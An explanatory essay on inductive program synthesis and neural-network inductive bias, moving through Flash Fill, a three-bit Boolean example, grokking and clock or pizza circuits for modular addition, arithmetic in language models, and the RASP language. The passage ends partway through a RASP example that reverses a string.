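# Inductive program synthesis and how neural networks choose among solutions that fit the data

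## Synthesising programs from examples and training networks

Inductive program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs from examples of what they should do. A user gives a synthesiser some inputs and the correct output for each, and it returns a program that reproduces those outputs. Training a neural network also turns examples into a function from inputs to outputs, but the function is represented by a long list of numbers instead of code. In both cases, many functions fit a finite set of examples, and they give different outputs on inputs that the user never supplied. A synthesiser's designer writes down rules for choosing among these functions. When a network is trained, the choice depends on its structure, its starting point and the training procedure, and researchers are still working out what rule that choice follows.

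### The synthesis problem

In program synthesis, a program is a finite composition of basic operations that maps inputs to outputs. Different programs can compute the same function, as "add x to itself" and "multiply x by two" do. A grammar, or domain-specific language, defines which programs a synthesiser may write. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, uses a small arithmetic grammar in which an expression is a number, the sum of two expressions, or the product of two expressions. Applying these rules repeatedly produces every program in the language. Each program is a tree with operations at the branching points and numbers at the leaves.

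Given a grammar $G$ and examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$, the problem is to find a program $p$ that $G$ allows and for which $p(x_i) = y_i$ for every $i$.

Finding a program that fits the examples is hard, and the program may still not be the one the user wanted. Solar-Lezama imagines a user who wants the factorial function and supplies a single example, factorial(6) = 720. The factorial program fits, but so do a program that multiplies its input by 120 and one that always returns 720. The user could also show the working, 6 × (5 × (4 × (3 × (2 × 1)))), which researchers call programming by demonstration. Usually, though, the synthesiser gets only inputs and outputs, so there has to be some other reason to think that a program that fits is the one the user had in mind. In *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh list the same two obstacles, the enormous number of programs to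 search and the ambiguity of what users want.

### From LISP functions to spreadsheets

Hardy (1975), in *Synthesis of LISP Functions from Examples*, described GAP, a system that took one input-output pair and inferred the function "obviously" intended by it, in LISP, a programming language built around lists. The quotation marks are Hardy's, and what counted as obvious depended on the knowledge of LISP programming that Hardy had put into the system.

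Two years later, Summers's *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* presented a more systematic method. His THESYS system first derives the specific computation that turns each example's input into its output. It then derives the tests that select the right case in the program, and finally looks for recurrence relations, which are regularities in how the computation for one example builds on the computation for another. Summers proved that certain recurrence relations are equivalent to general program templates, so a regularity across a few short examples could be turned into a recursive program. Solar-Lezama calls the algorithm important but relatively brittle. In 1978 Alan Biermann published a method for inferring a restricted class of LISP programs, and *TERPRET* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) traces the field back at least to Summers and Biermann.

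Researchers in a neighbouring tradition represented programs as logical rules. Gordon Plotkin formalised generalisation from examples in logic around 1970, Ehud Shapiro built a working system in 1981, and Stephen Muggleton named the field inductive logic programming in 1990. Such a system receives positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, and must return rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative ones.

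Meanwhile, most AI researchers moved to machine learning, which infers functions from large amounts of noisy data rather than a few careful demonstrations. In the 1990s, Tessa Lau and others brought machine learning ideas back into programming by example. One was the version space, which is the set of all hypotheses in a language that agree with the examples so far. According to Solar-Lezama, the excitement faded once it became clear that the systems did not work well enough to be practical.

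Synthesising programs from examples did work in a tool for spreadsheets. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied online help forums for Excel and found that people mostly used examples to explain what they wanted. In one exchange, a user wanted to extract numbers such as 865-000-0000 from longer strings. An expert suggested taking the twelve characters after the first closing bracket, but this failed on a row that had no bracket. The expert then suggested taking the first hyphen with the three characters before it and the eight after it, but this failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY. The expert's last program searched for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, which satisfied the user.

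Each of these programs fitted all the examples the expert had seen when writing it, but even the last was only one of several candidates. Gulwani points out that the expert could have required digits where the program accepted any character, or required the number to begin with 865, and the results on the user's spreadsheet might never have differed. Gulwani calls such programs observationally equivalent on the inputs at hand.

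The synthesiser in that paper replaces the forum expert. It writes programs in a language of string operations that Gulwani designed around the tasks on the forums. It ranks the programs that fit the examples, and can ask the user for the correct output on a row where those programs give different results. It typically needed one to four rounds of examples and took less than a tenth of a second per round on average. Microsoft shipped the work as Excel's Flash Fill feature in Office 2013, and Solar-Lezama counts it as the first commercial application of program synthesis.

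### Training a network in the same terms

Solar-Lezama treats machine learning as a special case of synthesis in which the specification consists of data. A network's architecture then corresponds to a synthesiser's grammar. It consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the operation each unit performs. A common type of unit multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The engineer fixes the architecture in advance but not those numbers, which are called weights. Choosing the weights corresponds to choosing a program from the grammar.

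A network with weights $\theta$ computes a function $f_\theta$. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the map from $\theta$ to $f_\theta$ the parameter-function map. Its counterpart in program synthesis is the interpreter, which maps a program's text to the function it computes. Both maps send many descriptions to the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes $\theta$ but not $f_\theta$, much as swapping the two sides of a sum changes a program's text but not its value.

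A synthesiser checks whether a program fits. Training instead uses a loss, which measures by how much the network misses, for example the average squared error

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

A loss of zero means that the network reproduces every example. Gradient descent reduces the loss in small repeated steps, though it does not always reach zero. Each step moves the weights $\theta$ a little in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

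The analogy between program synthesis and network training is weaker in two respects. First, weights vary continuously, so there is usually a slightly better set of weights close to the current one, and the gradient points towards it. Changing one operation in a program can alter its output completely, and an ordinary grammar has no gradient to follow. Second, training searches over weights, but success on new inputs depends on the function those weights compute, which is why Valle Pérez and colleagues emphasise the map from weights to functions so heavily.

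Program synthesis also differs from network training in that it produces source code rather than weights. Gaunt and colleagues built TERPRET so that a researcher could specify a synthesis problem once and give it to either gradient descent or conventional solvers. The intended result in both cases is readable source code. They saw two advantages in source code over weights. People can inspect, debug and modify it, and programming languages are designed to make the algorithms people want easy to express, so a learner that writes in such a language has a useful bias towards those algorithms. They expected no such benefit for a task like classifying images, because nobody designed a programming language for that.

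### Why examples never settle the answer

A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the $2^n$ possible inputs of $n$ bits, so there are $2^{2^n}$ such functions. Each new example fixes the output for one input, so $2^{2^n - m}$ functions fit $m$ different examples. On any input outside the examples, exactly half of these functions output 1 and half output 0. Further examples reduce the number of functions that fit, but the split stays even on every input the user has not supplied. Agreement with the data therefore gives no reason to predict one output over the other on those inputs.

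A learner needs some basis beyond the examples for its predictions, and this basis is called its inductive bias. In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote in a 1995 survey. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, describes it as a preference order among hypotheses. One well-known bias is a preference for short programs, which Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction extends to every computable hypothesis.

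The choice of language strongly biases which program is found. Solar-Lezama describes a small language for lists, with operations for sorting, joining, extracting part of a list and calling the program again on a shorter list. The only example turns the list from 1 to 8 into the list from 8 to 1. Infinitely many programs in a general-purpose language such as Python would do that, including some that work only for this list. In the small language, the shortest program that fits the example correctly reverses any list. A crude preference for short programs works here because the designer chose a language in which the correct program is short.

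The same ambiguity is more extreme for neural networks, because they often have far more weights than training examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues recount an influential experiment in which researchers gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images. Networks learned the random labels perfectly, in not much more time than they needed for the true ones. Random labels follow no pattern that could carry over to new photographs, so these networks can represent functions that fit the training set but are useless outside it. When a network trained on the true labels does well on new photographs, something must have steered training away from such functions.

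Once the loss reaches zero, it no longer distinguishes among the solutions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, so something else must determine which one training finds. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls the bias of deep learning implicit because nobody designed the algorithm to have it. Mathematicians have worked out exactly what this bias is in a few simple settings. One is a linear model with more weights than examples, trained on squared error with every weight starting at zero. Among all the weight vectors that fit, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps arrives at the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent on a common family of losses converges towards the boundary with the widest margin on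 either side. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that other optimisers can select different solutions.

These results concern very simple models. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the analysis of step-by-step training from two layers to more, but still for networks without the non-linear units that practical networks depend on. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a general theory is emerging. An exact statement of the bias of ordinary networks would have to be a large part of that theory.

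### Three input bits

A problem with three input bits is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the examples map 000 to 0, and map 100, 010 and 001 to 1. Of the 256 Boolean functions of three bits, 16 fit these four examples, and they differ only in their outputs on 110, 101, 011 and 111.

The grammar contains the variables $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and the operations AND, OR, NOT and XOR, where XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The size of a program is the number of nodes in its tree, counting every operation and every appearance of a variable. We want to find the size of the smallest program that fits the examples.

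Starting from 000, flipping any one bit changes the output, so a program that fits has to mention all three variables. Joining three variables takes two operations with two inputs each. That already makes five nodes and leaves no room for NOT, so the smallest candidates combine two variables and then combine the result with the third. Neither operation can be AND, because with AND in either position at least one of the inputs 100, 010 and 001 would give 0. OR and XOR both work in both positions. With four ways to pick the operations and three ways to pick the variable that stands alone, there are twelve programs, ignoring the order in which one writes the two sides of an operation. Several of them compute the same function, and eight different functions remain:

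| Program with five nodes | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1$ OR $x_2)$ OR $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(x_1$ XOR $x_2)$ XOR $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $(x_1$ XOR $x_2)$ OR $x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(x_1$ XOR $x_3)$ OR $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(x_2$ XOR $x_3)$ OR $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(x_1$ OR $x_2)$ XOR $x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(x_1$ OR $x_3)$ XOR $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
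| $(x_2$ OR $x_3)$ XOR $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is three-way OR, which outputs 1 on every unseen input. The row below it is parity, which outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd. A preference for small programs cuts the sixteen functions to eight, but this helps surprisingly little in predicting the unseen outputs. Four of the eight output 1 on each of 110, 101 and 011, and five output 1 on 111.

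If we remove XOR from the grammar, the argument about five nodes still holds, but OR is the only operation left that can fill either position, so three-way OR is now the only smallest program that fits the examples. Parity can still be expressed by replacing $a$ XOR $b$ with ($a$ OR $b$) AND NOT ($a$ AND $b$), which has eight nodes when $a$ and $b$ are single variables. Parity needs this replacement twice, and the eight-node expression appears twice inside the larger one. The total is four operations, plus twice eight, plus two appearances of the remaining variable, which makes 22 nodes. A cleverer expression may save a few nodes, but none can get down to five. Parity has gone from tying for smallest to being far larger than three-way OR, even though the examples and the preference for small programs are the same.

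A network can also fit the same four examples in more than one way. Let $s$ be the number of ones in the input. The network has three units, which output $s$, $s-1$ and $s-2$, or zero where these would be negative. Its output is $a$ times the first unit plus $b$ times the second plus $c$ times the third, and anything above one half counts as a 1. The weights $(a, b, c) = (1, -1, 0)$ give three-way OR, and $(1, -2, 2)$ give parity. In all four examples $s$ is 0 or 1, so the second and third units output zero, and the average squared error is $\frac{3}{4}(a-1)^2$, which doesn't depend on $b$ or $c$.

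If training adjusts only these three weights, gradient descent brings $a$ to 1 and leaves $b$ and $c$ at their starting values. If all three start at zero, it ends at $(1, 0, 0)$, the solution of smallest norm. The network then outputs 2 on inputs with two ones and 3 on 111. Both outputs count as 1, so the network computes three-way OR. If $b$ starts at $-2$ and $c$ at 2, gradient descent still reaches zero loss, but the network computes parity. Real training also adjusts the weights inside the units, and no calculation this simple predicts where it will end.

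Anyone who builds a synthesiser for this problem has to settle five questions explicitly: which language it writes programs in, and in particular whether that language includes XOR; which solutions remain after the four examples; how it ranks those solutions and breaks an eight-way tie; in what order it tries programs, since it may stop at the first one that fits; and whether, after building XOR from other operations, it keeps the result as a new operation for the next problem. Gordon and desJardins class the choice of language as representational bias and the order of search as procedural bias, and one can read both off a synthesiser's code. A network trained on the same four examples also ends up computing one of the sixteen functions. Its engineer chose an architecture, a distribution of starting weights and a step size, but one cannot read the answers to the five questions off those choices.

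## The claim that training a network finds programs

A program synthesiser can only produce programs, whereas training a network produces a list of weights. Researchers disagree about whether those weights amount to a program in any interesting sense. Many who study the internals of networks think they do. They hold that deep learning works because training searches for simple programs that explain the data, much as Solomonoff's ideal learner would, but with a practical amount of computation.

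This claim has three versions. The weakest is that a trained network computes its answers by combining small operations instead of looking them up in a table. A stronger version is that, among the solutions that fit the data, training selects the one that a synthesiser with a preference for simple programs would select. The strongest is that gradient descent builds up a solution in something like the way a synthesiser builds a program. Evidence for a weaker version doesn't establish a stronger one. For example, a network might contain a simple algorithm that training reached for reasons unrelated to simplicity.

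### The argument and what it would explain

The argument starts from networks in which researchers have found mechanisms made of parts. In one image classifier, the unit that detects cars takes its input from units that detect wheels, windows and car bodies. Such a mechanism counts as a program only if each part works on few inputs, because a part that could take in the whole input might be a lookup table. Every network is built from small operations by design, so the claim must be that training arranges them into a further, learned structure.

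The next premise is that training favours simpler mechanisms. The loss has no explicit term for this preference, and the argument for it is mostly that it would explain three things.

Generalisation is one piece of evidence for the claim. The same network can learn either true or random labels for a set of photographs, but it does well on new photographs only if it learned the true ones. This is what one would expect if training finds the simplest program that fits the data. True labels have a fairly short explanation that also applies to new photographs. Random labels have none, so the network stores them in a lookup table instead.

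The claim could also explain why very large networks succeed, even though classical statistics predicts that a model with far more weights than it needs will fit the noise in its data. A larger network contains more bad solutions, but a strong enough preference for simple ones would keep training away from them.

Networks with different starting weights, and sometimes different architectures, often converge on internal representations that a simple linear map can translate into one another. Perhaps only a few good programs exist for a given task, and separate training runs keep finding them.

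None of this evidence is decisive. A preference for smooth functions or small weights could explain why networks generalise even if they don't find programs. Defenders of the hypothesis accept that convergence might reflect the shared training method as much as the shared task. They also accept that nobody has explained how gradient descent could find simple programs so efficiently when every known exhaustive method is impractically slow.

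### A dispute about the word

People who work on program synthesis object to using the term for deep learning, because in their field it already means a set of practical techniques for searching constrained spaces of programs. Trying every program in order is among the first techniques that students learn, so one critic with a doctorate from a synthesis lab was baffled to see the term used for a general-purpose search that does not enumerate. Defenders had contrasted deep learning with methods in which the practitioner picks a representation to suit the problem, but the critic pointed out that practically every synthesiser works that way. "Program induction" would have been more familiar, but defenders prefer "synthesis" because "induction" suggests predicting sequences and because they expect gradient descent to construct its solutions piece by piece.

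The claim seemed almost obvious to the critic once they read "program synthesis" as "something like Solomonoff induction". If a network shares parts across tasks and computes intermediate results, it is hard to see what else it would be doing. But under the critic's weaker version of the claim, networks would be about as modular as biological systems or artificially evolved programs, with many fragile connections between the parts, and their solutions would be "simple-ish" but not the simplest.

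The difference between a fairly simple program and the simplest one affects what counts as evidence. A synthesiser that tries programs in order of size always returns a smallest program that fits the data. If a network learned the equivalent of a nine-node program when a five-node program would also fit, that result would match the critic's expectation and contradict a strict version of the claim about selection.

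### Addition modulo 113

The best evidence about what training produces comes from a very small task, addition modulo 113. It works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The task has 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of these pairs. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, combine layers of ordinary units with attention layers, which move information between positions in the input. This one had a single attention layer and 512 units. It scored each number from 0 to 112 and gave the one with the highest score as its answer.

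The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It first places each number on a circle, representing $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is called a frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$, which the attention layer and the units do using identities from school trigonometry:

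$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B,$$

and similarly for the sine. Finally, the network compares the result with every candidate answer $c$ and adds up the comparisons over five frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k \in \{14,\,35,\,41,\,42,\,52\}} \alpha_k \cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The coefficients $\alpha_k$ are positive and differ somewhat between frequencies. When $c$ is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. If each $\alpha_k$ were 1, the right answer would score 5, and the number just above it would score about −2.

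A single frequency would be enough to pick out the right answer in exact arithmetic, but the margin would be tiny. With only $k = 14$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is too large by eight scores 0.998, because eight steps at that frequency go almost exactly once around the circle. With all five frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network to test whether it actually used the formula. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. When they replaced the network's own scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss. These results are strong evidence that training produced an algorithm, at least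 in this network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in an image-generating model that learned its sums from pictures.

The algorithm formed gradually. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how badly it performed on its training pairs without them. The network did not use the frequencies for the first 1,400 passes through the training data. Over the next 8,000 passes, the trigonometric circuit grew steadily, but accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed because the memorised answers were still interfering. Accuracy jumped only when training removed the memorised answers.

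### Why the general solution wins

After a few hundred passes the memorised solution already fitted the training pairs. Why did training replace it? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the change to weight decay, which adds a penalty on the weight norm $\lVert\theta\rVert$ to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

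The loss $L$ in these experiments is cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the right answer's score rises further above the others, even after every answer is correct. Training therefore pushes scores up, which usually takes larger weights, while the penalty pushes weights down. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from a small weight norm. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can lower the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening the first and weakening the second. Grokking also requires the general circuit to form more slowly, since otherwise there would be no delay. In a simplified simulation, the delayed improvement disappeared when Varma and colleagues removed either condition.

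The argument that the general circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example, so it needs a larger norm to keep its scores up. The general circuit already gets new examples right and needs no change. With very few examples, memorising should be more efficient, and at some critical amount of data the two circuits should be equally efficient.

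This leads to predictions that nobody had tested. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned modular addition and continued training it on a small subset of the pairs. When the subset was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on the other pairs collapsed to near zero. According to the theory, the break-even point doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided. They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the break-even point. At least six reached only partial accuracy on the unseen pairs, and one of these got 83% right.

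A synthesiser biased towards short programs would show the same crossover, because a table of three sums is shorter than a program for modular addition, and a table of three thousand is much longer. This is the best support the modular addition case gives to the claim about selection, but it has three limitations.

First, the engineers chose this preference themselves when they penalised large weights. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect, and for this reason they call their explanation incomplete.

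Second, training doesn't seem to find the most efficient circuit available, since efficiency varied a good deal between runs. Varma and colleagues speculate that the starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with, and that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others. The circuits that training finds therefore seem closer to the critic's simple-ish solution than to the simplest one.

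Third, modular addition has two sharply different kinds of solution with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, so there may be no clear competition between two solutions to observe.

Architecture also matters. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tries to shorten the delay before a network generalises by building networks with less freedom to memorise, for instance by forcing them to treat $a + b$ and $b + a$ alike. This is similar to deleting an operation from the grammar in program synthesis.

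### Clocks and pizzas

Even for modular addition, researchers disagree about how many algorithms networks learn. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method described above the "clock". It has to multiply the sines and cosines of the two inputs, which attention can do because it multiplies one part of the input by quantities computed from another. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 with the attention fixed to average the inputs, and these networks also reached perfect accuracy, even though their attention could no longer do the multiplication that the clock requires.

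An ordinary clock face shows the idea. Take two hours and mark the point halfway between them, inside the circle. For 1 and 3, this point lies in the direction of 2. For 7 and 9 it lies in the direction of 8, exactly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and every other pair that adds up to 4 also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. So the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on, as if the circle were a pizza cut into slices. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary units, thanks to the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. The resulting score is

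$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The extra factor on the left is a weakness because the midpoint of opposite hours, such as 3 and 9, is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle isn't opposite on another. A pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three. When Zhong and colleagues checked the pizza formula against the scores from a single circle, it explained about 99% of the variation, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

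They then varied how much of the learned attention a network was allowed to use. Networks with little of it mostly learned pizzas and those with more learned clocks, though the switch took more attention in wider networks. Many networks fitted neither description. Of the transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had representations that passed a strict test for being circular. The tidy circles that make modular addition a persuasive example are therefore far from universal among networks trained on it.

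Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between clock and pizza networks. They studied groups of units that share a frequency, rather than single units, and included the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the signals entering the units formed the same flat disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They repeated the comparison over hundreds of training runs, recording which input pairs activated each unit most strongly. On a measure of the distance between two distributions, the two architectures differed by only about 0.02, while each differed by about 0.1 from a simpler network that adds the representations of its inputs directly. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering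 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further, treating all these networks as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors.

If that is right, convergence looks better supported than it did in 2023. But whether networks appear to converge also depends heavily on the level of description. Zhong and colleagues saw two programs where Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see one, partly in the same networks. There's no agreed way to settle this for networks, whereas with source code one could compare the two texts.

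### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and the method they learn looks less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many units each respond to a simple property of a sum and raise the scores of answers that have it. For example, one unit near the end of a model responds to results in a narrow range and to results with a certain pattern of digits, and the answers it promotes most are 5, 005 and 05. Other units respond to remainders or to exact values. No single unit computes the sum, and the model gets the right answer when enough units promote it.

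*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tested these units in three of Meta's Llama models, using arithmetic problems written in symbols, words and computer code. The units mostly kept the same type of heuristic across all three forms, though less so for division.

*Close enough?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which the layers of ordinary units estimated the size of the answer while the attention layers worked out remainders. The paper also reports evidence that models handle units, tens and hundreds in separate circuits, even when they read a number like 347 as a single symbol. When models get additions of about ten digits wrong, they are often off by one, and one explanation is that noise pushes the signal for a carry over a boundary. This can't happen in ordinary code, where a carry is either 0 or 1.

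Some newer results look more like a program. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that add two numbers using sines and cosines. The model uses the same base-10 addition for months, weekdays and hours, even though each wraps around at a different point. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the mechanism consists of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In a small model trained on sums with variables, *Assign and Add* (2026) found one circuit that does the addition whether the numbers appear directly or must be looked up first.

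The heuristics and the circles may be partly the same thing. A unit that responds to every result ending in 5 looks like a crude rule on its own, but together with units for the other final digits it could be one point on a circle with period 10. The circles don't account for everything the model does, though. The researchers had to multiply their changes to these features by ten to change Llama's answers, and they suggest that later parts of the network may not depend on the features alone. There is decent evidence that language models contain program-like parts for arithmetic, but much weaker evidence that they have one program for it.

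### Where one program ends and another begins

The disagreement about clocks and pizzas is an example of a more general difficulty that defenders of the hypothesis call the representation problem. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so it is unclear what it would mean for a particular list of weights to be a particular program.

A definition of the program a network has learned must refer to the network's mechanism, and so to its weights, because different programs can compute the same function. In the modular addition example, a complete table of all 12,769 sums and the trigonometric algorithm give identical answers on every input, but the example is meant to show that they are different programs.

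The space of weights can't be divided into regions with sharp boundaries, one for each program. If the weights change gradually from ones that clearly implement a table to ones that clearly implement the trigonometric algorithm, the network's scores change smoothly all the way, and there is no particular point at which the table stops and the algorithm starts. Functions do have sharp boundaries, because the network's answers change abruptly whenever one score overtakes another.

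Real networks do end up in between two methods. The network that got 83% of unseen pairs right had a memorising circuit and a general one of comparable strength. Zhong and colleagues suspect that some of their networks were part clock and part pizza. Even in an ordinary run, Nanda and colleagues saw one mechanism gradually replace another over thousands of passes. One could describe such a network as a program that runs two methods and adds their scores, but then the proportions would be part of the program, and they can take any value.

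The voltages in computer chips are continuous too, which creates a similar problem. Engineers solved it by deciding which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, and by designing circuits that avoid the values in between. Nobody has made such a decision for networks. Defenders of the hypothesis say that it needs a geometry of programs that does not exist yet. They are looking for one with singular learning theory, which studies the directions in which weights can change without affecting the function the network computes. Until someone supplies this geometry, researchers must judge case by case whether a network has learned a particular program, with the help of interventions like those on the modular addition network.

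### When a network looks messy

Researchers have reverse-engineered very few networks as fully as the one for modular addition. In most networks, a single unit responds to several unrelated things, and no algorithm is visible. The obvious conclusion is that most networks don't contain programs.

Defenders reply by citing a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early video games. They recorded the activity of its transistors and disabled them one at a time to see which games stopped working. They learned little about how the chip worked, although it was certainly running programs. A transistor may help to keep the score at one moment and draw a character at the next, so its role can't be described in terms of the game. Perhaps units in a network are like transistors, and researchers are looking at the wrong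 level.

Earlier studies found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this pattern came from the order in which the analysis arranged the numbers. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the analysis arranges the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a few frequencies stand out, the units fall into clear groups, and the network can be seen to do clock addition on the exponents.

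The microprocessor reply is reasonable as a warning against giving up too early. But if defenders of the hypothesis use it every time a search fails, the hypothesis becomes untestable. They would count clean results as support and blame messy ones on the researchers' tools, so no network could ever be evidence that training had found something other than a program. The opposite risk is that someone who can try unlimited ways of rearranging a network's activity will eventually find one that looks orderly.

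To avoid both problems, a defender of the claim would have to say in advance which description should reveal the program and which interventions should break it. The same description should also fail on a network known to have no general rule, such as one trained on random labels. For modular multiplication, the right description came from a branch of mathematics more than two centuries old. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a program for writing English prose or recognising a dog should look like, so a failed search for one is much harder to interpret.

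## What a grammar and an architecture can express

Nobody can write down a program for recognising a dog, but for small symbolic tasks researchers can work out in advance which programs a network could run. They can then use the comparison with program synthesis to make testable predictions.

A synthesiser's grammar determines which functions it can return, called its hypothesis language, and how long a program each function needs. In the three-bit grammar with AND, OR, NOT and XOR, parity has a program of five nodes. Without XOR, it needs about 22 nodes. If NOT is also removed, no program can compute parity, because changing an input from 0 to 1 in a program made only of AND and OR can never change the output from 1 to 0, as parity requires.

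A network's architecture also makes some functions easy to express, some hard and some impossible. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network, a group of ordinary units, processes each position separately. Depth limits how many of these steps can run in sequence, and width limits how many intermediate results a position can hold. Attention can only take weighted averages, and the weight between two positions depends on those two alone. One special symbol among $n$ contributes $1/n$ to an average, so if the network works with a fixed number of digits, this contribution rounds to zero when the input is long enough.

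Different rules are easier for different architectures. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on strings that start with b and contain an even number of a's. They then gave the networks openings that started with a, which broke the first rule but left the second possible to satisfy. An LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, followed the second rule 86% of the time. The transformer followed it 45% of the time, slightly below chance, though its runs varied widely. On more complex languages, such as a block of a's followed by equally many b's, the transformer did best.

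### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) turned the transformer's constraints into a programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Every value in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, as the feed-forward network does. A program moves information between positions with "select", which marks which positions each position reads, and "aggregate", which averages the values at the marked positions. Together, they correspond to an attention head, according to *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler from RASP programs to transformer weights.

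This program reverses its input:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select_all, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Suppose the input is "hey", so that `tokens` is [h, e, y] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2]. RASP provides `length` ready-made, but the first line shows how to compute it from the other operations. It puts a 1 at position 0 and zeros elsewhere, averages over all positions to get 1/3, and inverts this to get 3. In the second line, `length - indices - 1` is [2, 1, 0], so position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0:

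$$\text{flip} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

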